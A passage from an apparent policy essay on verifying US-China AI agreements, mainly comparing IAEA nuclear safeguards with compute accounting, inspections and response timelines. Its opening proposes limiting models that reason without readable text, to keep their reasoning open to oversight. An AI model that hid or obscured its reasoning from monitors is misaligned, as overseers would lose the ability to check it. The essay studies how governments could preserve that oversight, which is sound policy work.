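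### A commitment that expires

A permanent ban on reasoning without text would be a mistake, because researchers may find better ways to oversee models, and ordinary progress may leave the text with little value. A one-year commitment would be easier to accept. It could cover new models above a compute threshold and cap their opaque serial depth. It could also prohibit companies from rewarding the content of a model's reasoning without approval, and require joint tests before a company uses a model widely in-house.

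In the final months before the commitment expires, each side would want a model that reasons without text ready to launch. The rule should therefore apply when a training run starts, and the parties should decide on renewal at least six months before the end date. They would also need to permit small experiments with other designs, partly to learn how to monitor those designs.

Accidents will happen, as they have at Google and OpenAI, and harsh punishment would encourage companies to hide them. A developer that promptly reported an accident could return to the last checkpoint before it, or show outside reviewers that the accident had done little harm. Concealing a training penalty or refusing access to the reward program should count as a breach. The other parties could then suspend their own commitments, which would remove the violator's advantage but also end the protection for everyone.

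A one-year agreement could work first among American developers that already allow outsiders some access, if the government made it binding. The United States and China could start shared tests and a cap on depth with models whose weights are public. For secret models, both governments would have to let inspectors examine the training code, and neither has agreed to that.

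## Nuclear safeguards as a model for inspection and response

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, sends inspectors into nuclear plants around the world to check that governments do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires nearly every country without nuclear weapons to accept these checks, called safeguards. Several governments have broken the rules, so the agency's history also shows what happens after inspectors find a problem. AI proposals have not yet been tested in this way.

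### From a declaration to the Security Council

The safeguards cycle has six steps:

1. A government declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants.
2. Plant operators keep accounts of the material and report changes.
3. Inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras, so that they can tell whether anyone has moved material between visits.
4. Inspectors return to count and measure the material and compare the results with the accounts.
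5. About once a year, the agency decides whether all the evidence fits the declaration.
6. If it does not, the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors can find the government in non-compliance, meaning that it has violated its safeguards agreement. The Board then reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The accounts rest on a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

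If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find 107 kg, the missing 3 kg could be due to theft or measurement error. In a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, enough for several bombs. Chips are easier to count because each is a separate object with a serial number. Accounting for what the chips computed is more like measuring plutonium, because a small error in estimating their efficiency can hide a large training run.

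The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways to deceive inspectors, including falsifying records, substituting dummy fuel and borrowing material from another plant for an inspection. All three methods would also work with servers.

The United States and China have never had to accept full safeguards. They and the three other nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty let inspectors into selected facilities under voluntary agreements, and may withdraw material from safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency draws conclusions only about the selected facilities in these five countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Safeguards are therefore a poor precedent for rival powers inspecting each other, though a good one for inspecting Brazil or Japan. The US-Soviet missile treaty of 1987 is a closer precedent for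 rivals, because each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories.

### Eight kilograms and one month

The agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg. It also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a government would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if its factories were ready. The time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly match the conversion time, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

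| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Usual detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Compounds of highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The match is loose. A government that diverted plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could finish the bomb parts before the next one.

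In an AI agreement, the compute threshold would take the place of the significant quantity, and the time needed to reach it would take the place of the conversion time. Inspectors could then calculate how many missing chips should worry them:

N = T ÷ (r × t)

Here T is the threshold, r is the useful speed of one chip and t is the time between inspections. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the earlier figure of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for an H100, the answers are:

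| Time between inspections | H100s that could reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 41,000 |
| 30 days | 9,600 |
| 90 days | 3,200 |
| 1 year | 800 |

A declared site with 50,000 H100s could cross the threshold between weekly visits, so it would need continuous monitoring. Inspectors also could not ignore a hidden store of 800 chips, because it would reach the threshold after a year of running undisturbed and could then start again.

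The agency has used the 8 kg figure for decades, although the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium and critics have long called the figure too high. A compute threshold would go out of date much faster as training methods improve.

### Iraq: the sites nobody declared

Before 1991, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in the complex they had been visiting. Before the war, they had checked that Iraq's declaration was correct but had little power to check that it was complete.

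In 1993 the agency began a reform programme that led to the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Each government can still choose whether to accept it. Negotiators of an AI agreement should therefore include a right to visit undeclared sites from the start, since adding one later could take years and leave out the countries that most need inspecting.

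### North Korea: leaving the treaty

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium. The agency's measurements suggested a larger amount, and in 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

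North Korea expelled inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in December 2002. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, because it had already served nearly all of the notice period ten years earlier. The IAEA's Board reported the case to the UN Security Council that February, but the Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea tested a bomb.

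An AI treaty should at least restart the notice period when a country resumes a suspended withdrawal. It could also require that chips a country bought as a member stay under inspection after it leaves. That would be hard to enforce, but it would give the other parties a clear legal reason to act before the departing government had trained anything.

### Iran: detection without an agreed response

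An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, and the first UN sanctions followed in December 2006. A 2015 agreement limited enrichment and expanded inspections, but the United States left it in 2018. The Board again found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined the bombing.

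Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since. They have been unable to check 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which they are supposed to verify every month, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). At 60%, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing started.

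The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's Board in November that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of Iran's uranium for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of where material has been. If inspectors find the uranium, they can weigh it and recover much of the lost information. A gap in the monitoring of a data centre would be worse, because inspectors could not measure afterwards what computing had taken place. The operator could supply records, but inspectors would have no independent evidence that the records were complete.

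The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, urged Iran at a Security Council meeting in October to grant access immediately (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). Iran replies that it cannot discuss monitoring while the US president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and insists that the agency keep its information confidential. A list of declared data centres could also serve as a list of targets. Any AI treaty that permits military strikes, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, would give a government that fears attack a reason to keep inspectors out.

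*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that depend on rules for hardware. If the country expelled inspectors, as North Korea did, only the first group would be sure to keep working.

Governments sometimes leave whatever is hardest to inspect out of an agreement. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that the 1963 test-ban treaty did not cover underground nuclear tests, which would have required intrusive verification. An AI agreement that exempted military data centres would be easier to sign, but governments could then do prohibited work in those data centres.

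### Which tools could carry over to AI

Critics often dismiss the idea of an "IAEA for AI" because the technologies differ so much. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes no side on whether to create such an agency. She examines 24 of the IAEA's tools separately and asks whether each has an equivalent for AI models or compute. Her ratings consider technical difficulty, the need for cooperation between countries, political support and how soon the tool could be ready. She discusses three in detail:

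| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Collection of news, research papers, patents, company statements and chip shipping data | High |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a government must declare | Extra disclosures by companies about compute use, incidents and test results | Medium |
| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

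The agency's database collects new items automatically twice a day and labels each with the country and facility concerned. Analysts, each covering certain countries, then confirm or reject the items, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. A research group could build an AI version without anyone's permission, which is why Krawec rates it highly. She rates the hardware list low because no international body exists that could demand one.

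These ratings show how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how well it would detect cheating. A treaty would create the missing body, and the hardware list would then become one of the most useful tools, because inspectors need it to notice missing chips. Public information would still matter. An outside group exposed Natanz, and a leaked photograph or an odd purchase order could expose a data centre. Krawec recommends comparing public sources, the inspected party's reports and inspectors' own measurements, as the IAEA does.

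*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply past experience to the two main AI powers. The Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November, and its twelve authors include American and Chinese researchers. The paper draws on earlier US-China cooperation, examines how governments could turn broad goals into checkable claims, and presents oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Audits and site visits fit most naturally under oversight, cryptographic evidence about a computation under proof, and monitoring equipment built into chips or data centres under infrastructure.

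An agreement could use the approaches in that order, because work can start before new hardware is ready. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry. They also want both sides to be able to trust the research itself.

Two earlier cases show what such cooperation can look like. In 2017 China and the United States worked with the IAEA to replace the highly enriched fuel in a Chinese-built research reactor in Ghana. This was the easier case because neither country had to open its own facilities. In the second, a 2004 arrangement between the two governments provides for American officials to visit Chinese companies and check how they use sensitive American goods. Visits often stalled, and general appeals did not help. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department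 announced that it would restrict a company's purchases if its government blocked a check for 60 days, and restrict them further after another 60. China then allowed more visits, and by December the department had removed about two dozen Chinese companies from its list of unverified buyers.

### Responding before the training run ends

Governments that suspect a breach could respond in several ways, listed here from mildest to most severe. The times are rough estimates for AI, based partly on the nuclear cases.

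| Response | Time to take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Request an explanation | Hours to days | The suspect can stall |
| Send a special inspection | One day to several weeks | The suspect can refuse |
| Cut off cloud access | Minutes, once someone decides | Works only on chips that another country controls |
| Stop chip sales | Months | Does not stop chips already delivered |
| Impose sanctions | Months to years | Governments must agree, and a veto can block UN action |
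| Shut down the site | Minutes if the host government helps | The host may be the violator |

For the first step, the United States and China could use their new channel for AI incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the September proposal covered incidents that threaten national security. The two governments could also use the channel to ask about a suspicious data centre, if both agreed to answer by a deadline.

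A response can stop a run from crossing the threshold only if

detection time + decision time + time to take effect < T ÷ (N × r)

where N is now the number of chips at the site. Suppose 10,000 H100s begin a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes 29 days. Inspectors notice after ten days, wait five for an explanation and spend two on a visit. Governments then take a week to agree on cutting the power. The total is 24 days, so they stop the run with five days to spare. With 20,000 chips, the run crosses the threshold after 14.5 days, before the explanation is even due. With 100,000 it takes three.

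Diplomats cannot reliably work that fast, so the parties would have to agree on the first response in advance. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that do not depend on trust. One such brake could require a site to pause all large training jobs as soon as its records fail a check, until inspectors have resolved the failure. If 10,000 H100s rent for $2 an hour each, a false alarm that stopped them for two weeks would cost about $6.7 million. The parties could set up a fund to compensate innocent operators.

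The 2015 Iran agreement shows another way to prevent delay. If a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no member could block their return with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. This design is good for penalties, but 30 days is too slow to stop a training run on 10,000 chips.

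A late response can still be worthwhile, because a developer may want to train well beyond the threshold and a finished model still needs chips to run. Once training ends, however, inspectors would have to find every copy of the weights, which is much harder than shutting down a data center. Remote shut-off would help only if the chips already had it. Fines like the EU's might deter a company, but a government that had ordered the training could pay them.

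### Chip supply as leverage

Control over chips is the United States' strongest peaceful leverage, and it extended that control on 16 November with a new rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. The rule gives overseas data centres 90 days to obtain US licences (AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). Those that keep renting without a licence risk losing future chip shipments. Data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must also identify their end users (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

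The rule shows that the United States can put pressure on data centres abroad without a treaty or an inspector. It would be slow against a violation in progress, since a forbidden run could finish well before the 90 days were up.

Decisions about individual companies can take even longer. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, the company suspected of smuggling chips to China, in 2024, and officials checked its sites in mid-2025. In November 2026 Bessent said four agencies had favoured putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but Commerce, which was in charge, had not done so. Trump suggested that the department might have been trying to avoid a "blow up" with China. Megaspeed denies breaking any rules. Since one government has taken this long over a single company, a council of rival governments may take longer to act against a state.

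China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026)). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). China has effective countermeasures available because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which many industries need. It restricted rare earth exports in 2025.

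This resentment makes an agreement harder to reach, and the controls also use up the leverage an agreement would need. China already cannot buy the best American chips, so threatening to stop their sale would not deter it from cheating. Every new restriction also gives China another reason to build its own chips.

The United States could instead offer to relax some controls as long as China accepted inspections, and restore the controls after a breach. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology. Krawec suggests studying whether the IAEA's programme for sharing that technology could have an AI equivalent. Critics in Congress would object that China could stockpile the chips and then leave. Selling the chips in stages and keeping them in monitored data centres would reduce that risk. Renting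 out computing power would also reduce it, and would give the United States more leverage than selling chips because a rental can end in minutes.

Any penalties in a treaty would also have to apply to both sides. If American companies broke the agreement, China could suspend its own limits or restrict rare earth exports under terms both sides had accepted beforehand, though it could not punish them by withholding advanced AI chips.

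### Where the comparison breaks down

Material accounting suits chips much better than models because a model, unlike plutonium, can be copied. A one-terabyte model can be copied over a 100-gigabit-per-second link in 80 seconds. The copying may also leave no trace outside the machines that handled the file, whereas uranium work leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth and analyse months later. An agreement therefore has to prevent a dangerous model from being trained, or at least from leaving the building, because inspectors cannot count on recovering it afterwards.

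Nuclear inspectors can also tell civilian material from weapons material by measuring it. The reactor at Bushehr uses uranium enriched to 4.5%, while weapons need about 90%. AI chips can't be sorted this way, because the same chips can serve customers and train a forbidden model on the same day.

Private companies own most frontier models and the data centres that train them. Private firms also run nuclear plants in several countries, and governments apply the international rules to them through licences. But a reactor's design changes slowly, whereas an AI company may change its training methods every week and regards them as its most valuable secrets. AI inspectors would need much more technical knowledge than nuclear inspectors, and companies would try to hire them away.

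The civilian value of AI also makes severe responses disruptive. More than a billion people use AI, and hospitals, banks and software companies may rely on a data centre under suspicion. Governments would hesitate to switch it off, and a violator could deliberately mix forbidden training with essential services. The parties could reduce this problem by requiring large training jobs to run on separate machines with their own power supply, so that inspectors could stop training without interrupting other services.
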